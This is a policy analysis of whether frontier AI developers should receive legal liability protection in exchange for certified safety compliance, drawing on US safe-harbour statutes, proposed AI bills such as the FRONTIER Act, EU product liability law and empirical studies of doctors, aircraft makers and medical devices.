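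The criminal's role creates another difficulty. American courts increasingly hold that a third party's crime doesn't excuse a defendant who could have foreseen it, and developers' published warnings about misuse make it look foreseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, and that states could split the same way over AI. Judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they consider full liability unfair or unmanageable. Most viable claims settle, leaving no precedent to guide other companies, and a final judgment can take years or even decades.

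These obstacles weaken the threat of a lawsuit, and so reduce the value of a certificate that protects against one. The rich firm in the earlier example spends $19 million on safety when it expects to pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose instead that victims identify the right model half the time, prove causation in half of those cases, and convince a jury that the firm was careless in half of the cases where they prove causation. If the firm's own effort doesn't affect those chances, it expects to pay for an eighth of the harm and spends only about $6 million on safety. Its total expected cost is then about $13 million, so it would refuse to meet a standard costing $14 million even in return for complete protection from lawsuits. A legislature that wanted to attract such a firm with legal protection would first have to make it easier for victims to win.

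## Statutes that reward compliance with legal protection

American lawmakers have for decades offered companies legal protection in return for compliance, usually to spread a safety practice or to bring a risky but useful product to market. The effects of these laws, which are often all called "safe harbours", range from barely changing a lawsuit to leaving the victim with no claim.

### Six forms of protection

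The table runs roughly from the weakest form to the strongest.

| Form | What compliance does | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible evidence | The jury may take it into account | The victim proves carelessness, and the company may answer with its certificate |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes the company took reasonable care | The company proves it complied, then the victim has to overcome the presumption |
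| Affirmative defence | The company wins even if it was careless | The company proves it complied |
| Damages cap | The victim can recover only up to a limit | The victim proves the whole case, and the company proves it qualifies for the cap |
| Immunity | The victim has no claim, apart from listed exceptions | The company shows the law covers it, then the victim proves an exception, such as wilful misconduct |
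| Preemption | Federal law displaces the state claim | The company persuades a judge, usually before any jury hears the case |

In a negligence suit the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness, so a bare presumption of reasonable care adds little protection. Its strength depends on what the plaintiff must show to overcome it. The Texas presumption that saved Honda from a large verdict was powerful because the plaintiff had to prove that the federal standard was inadequate.

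A damages cap can give a developer almost no protection or near immunity, depending on the amount. In the earlier example, a cap that cut the rich firm's expected payments by three-quarters would give it the same incentives as the poor firm. The rich firm would then spend 9 on safety instead of 19, unless the standard required more.

### Data breaches in Ohio

In 2018 Ohio became the first state to offer such protection for data security. A company facing a tort claim that its poor security let hackers steal personal data has an affirmative defence if it proves that it followed a written security programme. The programme must reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO 27000 family. Customers can still sue for breach of contract.

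A court examines the company's security programme after the breach, with experts on both sides. The company doesn't need certification in advance, so it can't buy the defence from a lenient certifier. But it also can't be sure the defence applies until it has spent heavily on a lawsuit, which makes the incentive weaker than it looks.

Ohio also has a sensible rule for outdated standards. When the publisher of a framework revises it, companies have a year to comply with the new version or they lose the defence.

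Other states set different terms. Utah's 2021 law withholds the defence if the breach was caused by a threat the company knew about and didn't act on within a reasonable time. Connecticut protects compliant companies only from punitive damages, so victims still receive compensation for their losses. In 2025 Texas adopted a similar limit for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Florida's legislature passed a bill offering broader protection in 2024, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it, objecting that it would encourage companies to do the minimum to protect consumers' data.

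Utah's exception would matter more for frontier AI than for data security, because a frontier developer has often tested for the capability that later causes harm, while a hacked shop may never have heard of the flaw the hackers used. An AI version of Ohio's law would also lack a good framework to refer to. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework draws on decades of experience with break-ins, but the AI documents a legislature could name today, such as ISO/IEC 42001, set no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

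### Anti-terrorism products

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, companies worried that missing a single bomb could bankrupt the maker of a bomb detector. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which offers two levels of legal protection. One is designation by the Department of Homeland Security, which caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry and bars victims from claiming punitive damages.

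If the department goes further and certifies that the product is safe and works as intended, the seller is presumed not to be liable at all. This second level of protection is close to immunity in practice, because a victim can overcome the presumption only by proving that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when it submitted information to the department.

Two of the conditions would suit frontier AI. The insurance requirement guarantees victims some money, which Ohio's law doesn't. A seller can also lose the protection if it significantly changes its product without notifying the department, so the approval doesn't extend to a new design.

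The reason for the legal shield applies less well to AI. A bomb detector is meant to reduce a danger that somebody else created, and people may be less safe if fear of lawsuits keeps it off the market, whereas a frontier model can create the danger itself. A narrow shield would be easier to justify for AI products that resemble bomb detectors, such as a tool that finds software flaws before attackers do.

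Courts have seldom tested the Act, because its protections apply only to an attack that the department classifies as terrorism. The best-known attempt to use it followed the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas. MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel the gunman fired from, had hired a certified security company for the concert below. In 2018 MGM sued more than 1,000 victims, asking federal courts to rule that the Act barred their claims. MGM settled for $800 million before any court decided the question.

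### Pacemakers and balloon catheters

Two Supreme Court cases show that legal protection should depend heavily on the review behind it. A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing medical device safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. In both cases, the Court had to decide whether this law also barred injured patients from suing under state law.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed Lora Lohr's suit over a pacemaker that failed in 1990, forcing her to have emergency surgery. Medtronic had brought the device to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Such reviews took the agency an average of 20 hours. The FDA hadn't decided whether either design was safe, so a jury that found the pacemaker's design defective wouldn't contradict any federal decision.

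*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst during an operation to open Charles Riegel's artery. The catheter had gone through full premarket approval, which took an average of 1,200 hours. The FDA had examined the design, manufacturing, label and clinical evidence, and concluded that the likely benefits outweighed the risks. After approval, Medtronic couldn't make design changes that affected safety without the FDA's permission. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that federal law barred the claims of negligence and defective design.

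Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion argued that a jury sees only the patient a device has injured, whereas the FDA also considers the patients it has saved. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, thought Congress had passed the 1976 law to protect patients after earlier device disasters and hadn't intended to take away their right to sue. Even after *Riegel*, a patient can sue a manufacturer that broke the federal requirements.

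Very few medical devices receive this protection. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through its shorter review and fully approved 32. No frontier model has yet had a review like full approval, in which a public agency examines the evidence, decides whether the product is safe enough and controls later changes. The European Code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" is much closer to the comparison with an existing device that Medtronic relied on in *Lohr*. If a legislature gave today's AI certificates the protection that *Riegel* gave fully approved devices, it would displace a jury's judgement without replacing it with a comparable one.

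### Ball's exchange of oversight for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) contains the most influential proposal to give AI developers a liability shield. Dean Ball was then a fellow at several policy organisations, including Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI. He later advised the White House on AI and has since joined OpenAI, which would benefit from such a shield.

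Under the scheme, a legislature authorises a government commission to license private certifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each certifier publishes its own safety and security standards. Developers can choose a certifier or stay out. If a developer joins, the certifier audits it at least once a year, and a developer that passes is protected from tort claims when customers misuse its models to harm others. The certifier can withdraw the protection from a developer that stops complying. The commission reviews the certifiers periodically and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations, which ends the protection for every developer it certified.

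The shield doesn't protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. The intrusion at Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own testing, so OpenAI would have had no protection. The shield would protect a certified developer from a suit like the one over the Florida State University shooting unless the plaintiff could prove that one of these exceptions applied.

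Ball says certified developers should meet a "heightened standard of care", and expects competing certifiers to keep pace with the technology better than a government agency could. Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which aren't liable when a fraudster makes a call. The comparison is weak because a frontier model can supply expertise the criminal lacks, and its developer can train it to refuse, whereas a telephone company only carries the fraudster's words.

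The main objection is that developers would pick friendly certifiers, as in Lerner and Tirole's model, because every certificate would bring the same protection. The threat of losing a licence is supposed to prevent this. But revoking a large certifier's licence could expose several leading developers to lawsuits at once, so a commission might hesitate. If certifiers had to post a large bond, the commission could take money from it instead, a smaller penalty that it could use more readily.

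The exception for gross negligence also leaves a gap, because the victim would have to prove something considerably worse than ordinary carelessness. Without the shield, a court could find a developer negligent for skipping any worthwhile safeguard against misuse. The shield would usually leave the victim to sue a criminal with no money. A standard can close the gap only by requiring every worthwhile safeguard, including those nobody had thought of when the certifier wrote the standard.

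Ball suggests that legislators could limit the shield to harms below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. For larger harms, the developer would get only a presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. This would preserve victims' rights after the worst disasters, but it would remove liability where it works best, for the smaller losses that a leading developer could afford to pay.

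### SB 813 and credit for following frameworks

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have put much of this scheme into law. The attorney general would have licensed private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for personal injury and property damage. The bill didn't pass that year. California instead enacted SB 53, which has no liability shield.

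Other states have passed laws that give developers a defense for following frameworks, but only in cases the state brings. The Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 bans a short list of intentional abuses, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. A company has a defense if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covered systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. A developer that found and fixed a violation would have had a defense if it complied with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The legislature postponed the Act before it took effect.

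In both laws, only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so the defence protects a company from state penalties but doesn't block an injured person's negligence suit. The defence also rewards a company for finding its own mistakes, which is a better use of legal protection than rewarding it for the framework alone, and partly offsets the fear of creating evidence against itself.

### Verification under the FRONTIER Act

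Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives in July as H.R. 9925. Like SB 813, it would license verifiers based on their plans and revoke a licence when technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete. But it contains no liability shield for developers.

The strictest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that there are roughly five. Each must hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models used only internally.

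The IVO reports at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. It judges whether the developer's safety framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has a week to say whether the plan is enough. If new capabilities invalidate an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

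These provisions do much to prevent an old certificate from covering a new danger. The fines are less thorough. A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, provide access or file reports, but the bill sets no direct fine for running a model whose safeguards the IVO considers inadequate. The Commerce Department could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Without such rules, the government's main power over a model with inadequate safeguards is the emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk.

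The standard that IVOs apply is also lower than it first appears. The FRONTIER Act defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. A model with $50 billion in anticipated benefits and $40 billion in expected catastrophic harm would pass, even if the developer could cut that harm to $10 billion by spending another $1 billion on safeguards. Skipping those safeguards would be negligent under Learned Hand's test, because they would prevent far more harm than they cost.

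The FRONTIER Act's definition compares total benefits with total risk, whereas the test in negligence law is whether one more precaution is worthwhile. The definition therefore allows more danger as models become more useful. This would be a serious flaw if compliance gave developers immunity, but it matters less under the Act because they would still face negligence suits for omitting worthwhile precautions.

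ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that developers would make the first judgement about benefits and risks, even though they have a strong incentive to release. An IVO would check that judgement only for the largest developers, and its report might come after the release.

The bill does grant immunity to the IVOs. After a catastrophe, a plaintiff can sue the IVO that assessed the model only if the victim died or suffered serious physical injury and the IVO committed wilful misconduct. The plaintiff must prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases. A company that loses only property has no claim against the IVO, even for wilful misconduct.

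This immunity has no expiry date, unlike the temporary protection in ARI's August plan. An IVO that approves an unsafe model can lose its licence, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That gives IVOs a reason to report weaknesses, though possibly also to pad their reports with warnings.

### From a federal ceiling to a federal floor

Obernolte and Trahan had first released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years but let states regulate how the models are used, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but net-negative as written because it would preempt so many state laws.

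The July bill narrowed the preemption to disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could impose no "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets, although the word "new" alone might suggest that laws already in force are exempt.

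Injury claims should survive even under that version, because the FRONTIER Act preserves "generally applicable" laws that don't target AI developers, and ordinary negligence law fits that description. A developer might argue otherwise if a plaintiff said it should have commissioned an outside audit, since *Riegel* treated a duty under state negligence law as a "requirement" that federal law could displace. California's AB 316 does single out AI, but it would probably survive too, because it removes a defence without requiring disclosures, audits or reports.

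The larger risk was that federal law would freeze public rules at a low level. ARI pointed out that the preemption had no end date and would start at once, while the market for verifiers would take years to build. *Congress moves at tech pace* added that the preemption did not depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency requirements, states might still be unable to replace them.

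On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that changes the ceiling to a floor. State laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text hadn't appeared by 29 November. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes first, so the revised version will probably have to be introduced in the new House, which will have a Democratic majority.

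Much depends on how the text defines "more protective". If courts compare laws provision by provision, New York could keep its more detailed requirements for safety frameworks, while the July bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, if the revision keeps it, would replace California's 15-day deadline. If courts compare whole statutes, a state law that is stricter in some respects and looser in others could lead to years of litigation.

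A floor lacks some of the simplicity that industry wants from a federal law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in estimating the cost of a few frontier safety statutes that apply to a handful of rich companies. Letting a state demand more of those companies as models improve seems worth the extra paperwork.

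### Strict liability instead of a shield

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has taken the opposite approach with a model bill based on strict liability. A certificate couldn't protect a developer under such a law, because the court wouldn't consider how careful the developer had been. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, argued in a 2025 essay that building and running highly capable, general and autonomous AI should count as an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that includes blasting with explosives.

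Strict liability avoids the capping effect of a shield, and victims don't have to find experts who can identify the missing safeguard. They still have to prove that the system caused the harm, and a developer with limited assets, like the poor firm in the earlier example, would still spend too little on safety. Strict liability therefore works better with compulsory insurance or a minimum safety standard, and a government can require certification as well.

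The approach could also discourage useful releases, because a developer would pay for harms that no reasonable precaution could prevent, while its customers kept many of the benefits. This drawback is easier to accept for the most dangerous systems than for chatbots in general.

### Conformity and defective products in Europe

European law treats proving compliance to a regulator separately from defending against a victim's claim. Under the EU AI Act, a model that meets a "harmonised standard" gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume it satisfies the legal duties the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request and the EU has published in its Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have this status. Until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, developers can rely on the Code of Practice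 to demonstrate compliance, but doing so doesn't give them the formal presumption.

The presumption doesn't protect a developer from injury claims. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, imposes strict liability and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, and countries can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability. Businesses can't use the directive to recover their own losses, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need a different claim.

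Under the directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. If the product met the rules, the court considers that but does not presume the product was safe. It is not yet clear whether the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models count as mandatory product safety rules under the directive.

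A manufacturer can avoid liability if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect. This would rarely help a frontier developer, since the AI Act hardly ever requires a particular design. A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time, although countries may restrict that defence. A certificate wouldn't establish this, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and the auditor may not have checked for it. A developer whose own unpublished tests had revealed the danger would find this argument very hard to make.

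The directive also helps victims obtain evidence. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes the product defective. When a case is too technical for the victim to prove without excessive difficulty, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if that is likely. European victims will therefore be able to get the test results behind a certificate more easily than most Americans.

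## Natural experiments with liability rules

A liability shield reduces safety only if the people it protects start taking less care. The best evidence on whether they do comes from places where a legislature or court changed the liability rules. Companies choose whether to seek a certificate, so certified companies may have been safer already. But a change in liability rules applies to careful and careless people alike, usually for reasons unrelated to how safe any one of them is. Researchers can compare the people affected with similar people whose legal position stayed the same.

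Natural experiments with liability rules can mislead, because legislators often change these rules during a crisis, when behaviour may be changing anyway. The closest cases concern doctors, aircraft makers and medical device companies, not frontier AI developers.

### A new standard for doctors

American courts have traditionally judged doctors by the custom of their profession. States used to compare doctors with colleagues in the same area, but most switched to a national standard in the second half of the twentieth century. The switch raised the legal standard in areas where care was worse than average, because poor local habits no longer excused doctors, and lowered it in areas where care was better, because doctors there could now drop to the national level without being negligent.

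Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, used the switch to test both directions. They compared how care changed in the roughly 16 states that changed their rule between 1977 and 2005 with how it changed in the other states, and made separate estimates for states that had started above and below the national average. The working-paper version (Frakes and Jena, 2015) describes the data, which came from a national survey of about 260,000 hospital stays a year over the same period.

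The study used four measures of poor care: the death rate among patients admitted for conditions such as heart attacks and strokes, the rate of admissions that good care outside hospital should have prevented (such as those for a ruptured appendix), severe tears during childbirth, and preventable complications of delivery.

| Measure of poor care | Change where care had been worse than average | Change where care had been better than average |
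|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | −7% | +5% |
| Avoidable admissions | −42% | −1% |
| Severe tears in childbirth | −33% | +5% |
| Preventable delivery complications | −33% | +12% |

These figures come from the simplest version of the analysis. They are exact conversions of the paper's logarithmic estimates, so the drops are smaller and the rises slightly larger than in the paper's own approximations, which include a 54.5 percent drop in avoidable admissions and an 11 percent rise in delivery complications.

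Care improved a great deal in states where the new standard was stricter. The improvement began after the switch, so these states probably weren't already catching up. When Frakes and Jena allowed each state its own long-term trend, the drops in avoidable admissions and delivery complications remained large and statistically significant, but the changes in the other two measures could have been due to chance.

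The evidence on the capping effect comes from the states with better care. If the law had been holding doctors there above the national level, care should have worsened after the law changed. Three of the four estimates point that way, but they are mostly too small to distinguish from zero. Adding controls for patients, hospitals and local incomes cut the apparent rise in delivery complications from 12 percent to about 3 percent. The same controls raised the estimated increase in deaths to about 9 percent, but most of that increase came before the law changed, so the law probably didn't cause it.

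The evidence is thinner than the number of hospital records suggests, because the results depend on about 16 states split into two groups. The study could have missed a decline of a few percent. In the published paper, Frakes and Jena are suitably cautious, saying only that they found no evidence of deterioration after reforms that "arguably condone the delivery of lower quality care".

The reform also gave less protection than a safe harbour. A doctor accused of negligence still had to defend the treatment of a particular patient, with experts on both sides, and some doctors probably took more care than the standard required in case the jury misjudged it. A developer whose certificate gave full protection from liability could end the case by showing it.

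Doctors may still be slow to go beyond a standard. Healthcare Economist (2026) summarises research on vaginal births after a previous caesarean that used records from 1990 to 2002, when professional guidance on these births changed. Doctors judged by national custom were less likely to adopt an innovation before it became part of that custom, and more likely afterwards. An ageing AI standard could slow the spread of new safeguards in the same way, though probably less strongly, because a doctor who tries an unusual treatment risks a lawsuit if it goes wrong, whereas hardly anyone would sue a developer for adding a safeguard the standard didn't require.

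### Smaller penalties for the same mistakes

Frakes and Jena compare a new standard of care to a new speed limit. They also studied caps on malpractice damages, which are like a smaller speeding fine. Nearly thirty states cap damages for pain and suffering, which make up more than half of a typical award. None of the four measures got clearly worse after a state adopted a cap. The margins of error exclude a rise of more than about 7 percent in hospital deaths or 4 percent in avoidable admissions, and cancer screening rates barely changed.

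Frakes and Jena warn against concluding from this that doctors ignore the law, so it may support limits on a developer's damages less than it seems to. When courts judge doctors by professional custom, most doctors only have to do what they and their colleagues would do anyway, so a smaller penalty removes little pressure. Insurers also pay most awards, and a doctor's premiums usually don't depend on that doctor's own record. Researchers disagree about whether caps reduce the number of lawsuits.

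Those explanations fit frontier developers poorly. In an ordinary negligence case, a court can require more care than is customary in the industry. A company as large as Google can also pay for most ordinary harms out of its own profits. Capping the damages it owes would probably weaken its incentives more than a cap weakens a doctor's.

### Soldiers who can't sue

Full immunity does seem to change how doctors behave. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied the US Military Health System, which insures service members and their families. The system costs about $50 billion a year (NBER, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*). During the study period, active-duty patients treated at military hospitals couldn't sue for negligent care. Relatives treated at the same hospitals could sue, as could any patient treated at a civilian hospital.

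Soldiers and their relatives differ in age and health, so a simple comparison of their care would be biased. Both groups can sue civilian hospitals, so the gap in their care there shows how much it would differ even with the same right to sue. Frakes and Gruber also used closures of military hospitals, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health.

A study of military hospitals found suggestive evidence that immunity from liability cut inpatient spending by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the reduction came from fewer diagnostic tests, according to an interview about the study, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*. The effect could be larger for people who pay damages themselves, because when a soldier's relative sues over care at a military hospital, the defendant is the government, not the doctor.

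This is the most direct evidence that a legal shield reduces precaution. It is harder to tell whether the lost precaution was worth having. Suppose that skipping a test causes one extra death per 10,000 patients. Among 100,000 patients, that would add ten deaths to an expected 2,000, but the total would typically vary by about 45 through chance alone, so the study could easily miss the effect.

The same problem is worse with tests for dangerous AI capabilities. A test that has found nothing in ten models can seem wasteful even if it would find a danger in the eleventh, and a developer shielded from liability would have less reason to keep running it. Some of what the developer dropped might indeed be paperwork meant to impress a jury. A regulator couldn't tell from outcomes for years which tests had been useful, so it would have to judge each abandoned test on its merits.

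### Aircraft past their eighteenth birthday

Before 1994, the makers of small aircraft could face lawsuits over any plane they had ever built, including some from the 1930s that were still flying. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended the maker's liability once an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats was 18 years old. About 65 percent of the American small-aircraft fleet was already that old, so the owners of those planes immediately lost the right to sue the maker.

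Removing the maker's liability changes the incentives of both the maker and the owner. If a crash costs $1 million and the maker would have to pay 70 percent, the maker has $700,000 at stake and the owner has $300,000. Without the maker's liability, the owner bears the full $1 million. In most industries, the maker would then spend less on safety and the owner would take more care, so accidents could go up or down.

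Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year limit to separate the maker's response from that of owners and pilots. The maker can do little to change a plane it built 18 years earlier, so a sudden change in accidents at that age should come from owners and pilots. In an earlier version with the same title, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from records covering more than 210,000 between 1982 and 2003.

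Ending manufacturers' liability for some planes reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6 percent, Tabarrok reported in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners flew the exempt planes less, which explains some of the drop, and less often at night. Pilots were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. These changes all suggest that people took fewer risks once they could no longer sue the manufacturer, even though a crash already endangered their lives.

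The result doesn't show that protecting manufacturers makes their products safer, because the study deliberately held the manufacturer's effort constant. For the same reason, it doesn't test the capping effect, which concerns that effort. The law also gave designers of new planes little reason to take less care, because they remained liable for the first 18 years and later damages are heavily discounted. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a dollar of damages due 18 years from now costs the maker only 18 cents today.

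Manufacturer liability may also reduce safety by keeping older products in use. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, and attributes a 90 percent fall in sales of new small aircraft to that rise. Owners kept flying older planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to choose home-built planes, which crash more often. A recession in the early 1980s also hurt sales, so liability may not explain the whole decline.

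The home-built planes have a close parallel in AI, but the ageing of the fleet does not, because AI customers replace their models far sooner than pilots replace their planes. If liability made the leading American models much more expensive, some customers would switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Some of these models come from developers that an American court would struggle to reach.

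### Medical devices after Riegel

The Supreme Court's 2008 ruling in *Riegel*, which blocked many injury claims over fully approved medical devices, comes closer to an exchange of legal protection for outside review. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tracks 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. After the ruling, lawsuits over fully approved devices fell relative to those over high-risk devices that went through the FDA's shorter review. The ruling therefore did protect companies from lawsuits, even though plaintiffs' lawyers tried to get around it by alleging manufacturing faults instead of bad designs.

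Galasso and Luo did not test whether the protected devices became less safe, but some of their other findings make this plausible. Companies facing mass lawsuits over a device devoted a larger share of their patents to safety while the litigation lasted. Devices they introduced during and after the litigation also led to fewer reports of death and injury. If lawsuits push companies to design safer devices, blocking lawsuits may remove that incentive.

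Lawyers usually sue over the worst devices, so later devices would probably have looked better even without the lawsuits. The data also did not include how many patients used each device, so a device with fewer reported injuries may simply have had fewer users.

The litigation also slowed companies down. It lasted about seven years on average, and during that time a company was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device of the type in dispute. Among fully approved devices, this slowdown disappeared after *Riegel*. Such a delay hurts patients waiting for a better pacemaker, but it could be useful in a race to build more dangerous AI models. A liability shield might therefore increase risk by speeding up releases, even if developers tested each model as carefully as before.

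Liability also depended on whether the public could see reports of device problems. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA collected 5.8 million such reports in a database hidden from the public. Galasso and Luo found that public reports were associated with more litigation, but hidden ones were not. A government that keeps reports of AI incidents confidential could therefore weaken liability without passing a liability shield.

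No adequate study seems to have measured how *Riegel* affected device safety. Such a study would need injuries per patient, which researchers could estimate from insurance claims for implants. They could compare devices designed before and after 2008, under full approval and under the shorter review, and check whether safety had declined at the manufacturers with the best earlier records. Even then, finding no change would be weak evidence. Most federal appeals courts that had considered the question were already blocking the kind of lawsuit that *Riegel* barred, so many companies may have felt protected before the 2008 ruling.

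### The missing study of Ohio's safe harbour

Ohio's data-security law should offer an even closer test, because a company earns liability protection by following a recognised framework. When the law took effect in 2018, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse predicted in *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* that it would encourage a race to the bottom. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction with a credible comparison of security spending or breaches.

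Comparing Ohio and Utah would help test whether easy terms lead companies to do the minimum. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, points out that Ohio requires companies to comply with their security programmes, while Utah requires only reasonable compliance and also accepts programmes that companies design themselves. If easy terms do have this effect, security should have slipped more in Utah than in Ohio.

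Researchers could study how a state's liability rules affect security by scanning organisations' internet-facing systems from outside, or by using old scans, to see how long known flaws went unrepaired. Breach counts would be a poor measure. Every US state required companies to disclose breaches by 2018, but a company with bad security may not notice a break-in. Hospitals and credit unions would make better subjects than national companies, which face lawsuits in many states at once.

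The study would compare these organisations in Ohio with similar ones in neighbouring states, starting a few years before the law. The most important result would be whether those that had repaired flaws fastest slowed down after 2018. If they did, and the slowest sped up, the law had both a capping and a raising effect. If neither group changed, the protection may have been too uncertain to matter.

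### Why developers may respond differently

Doctors had reasons beyond the law to keep up good care. Frakes and Jena suggest that doctors learn good practice from experience and from colleagues, so habits formed under legal pressure can outlast it. American doctors have also often earned a fee for each service, so extra care can bring in money. AI safety researchers have professional norms too, but the executives who set release dates also answer to investors, and extra testing takes money and time. I expect a developer that exceeds a certification standard to be more tempted to reduce its safety effort to the required level than doctors were to reduce their care.

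The aircraft study's main lesson for AI is that a customer who couldn't sue a shielded developer, such as a bank, would have a stronger reason to test the model itself before using it. That helps when the bank would suffer the harm, but it doesn't protect someone who catches an engineered disease, because that person can't take a similar precaution, such as inspecting a model or postponing a flight.

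Aircraft accidents are also common enough to study. About 13 percent of the planes in the records had at least one accident between 1982 and 2003, which gave Helland and Tabarrok thousands of cases. A handful of frontier developers would probably have too few serious incidents for a study to detect a 13.6 percent drop.

All these experiments involve harms that a doctor's insurer or a large manufacturer can usually pay for, so they are most informative about ordinary AI harms, such as data leaks and bad medical advice. None of them tests the effort model's prediction that when a harm would bankrupt the developer, a liability shield would reduce safety effort only a little and a demanding standard could increase it a lot.

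State laws are unlikely to provide a better experiment. A frontier developer trains one model for the whole country, and California has only about an eighth of the American population, so a liability shield there would remove a small part of the developer's expected liability and leave researchers no similar developer without the shield for comparison. A federal shield limited to one type of harm would be more informative. If it covered hacking but not harmful advice to users, researchers could check whether each certified developer moved staff and testing hours away from preventing hacking after the protection began.

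## What frontier developers have done so far

The leading American developers have worked for about a year under public safety rules, mainly California's SB 53 and the European Code of Practice, which only Meta declined to sign. This record gives some idea of how these companies respond to an outside standard, but not of how they would respond to a liability shield, because neither set of rules protects a compliant company in court.

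The most useful evidence would be a practice that a developer started, strengthened, weakened or dropped when a requirement appeared, while developers not subject to the requirement made no such change. Timing alone can't show that a requirement caused a change, because companies anticipate rules. Signatories were supposed to comply with the Code from August 2025, a year before enforcement began. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A developer could have adapted at any of these dates.

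The content of a change is often a better clue to why a company made it. If a company adds exactly the risk that a law lists to the document it writes for that law, the law is the likely reason. If it shuts down experiments just after one goes wrong, it is probably responding to the accident.

### Frameworks before and after the rules

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the leading companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, so most of them had a framework before either set of rules applied.

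| Developer | Before August 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, with no firm threshold for hacking | Signed the Code, wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53, and dropped hacking from its own policy in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework since 2023, which stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 | Signed the Code, wrote a separate framework that covers manipulation and loss of control, and paused some training in August 2026 |
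| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024 | Google signed the Code, and version 3.0 of the framework added harmful manipulation in September 2025 |
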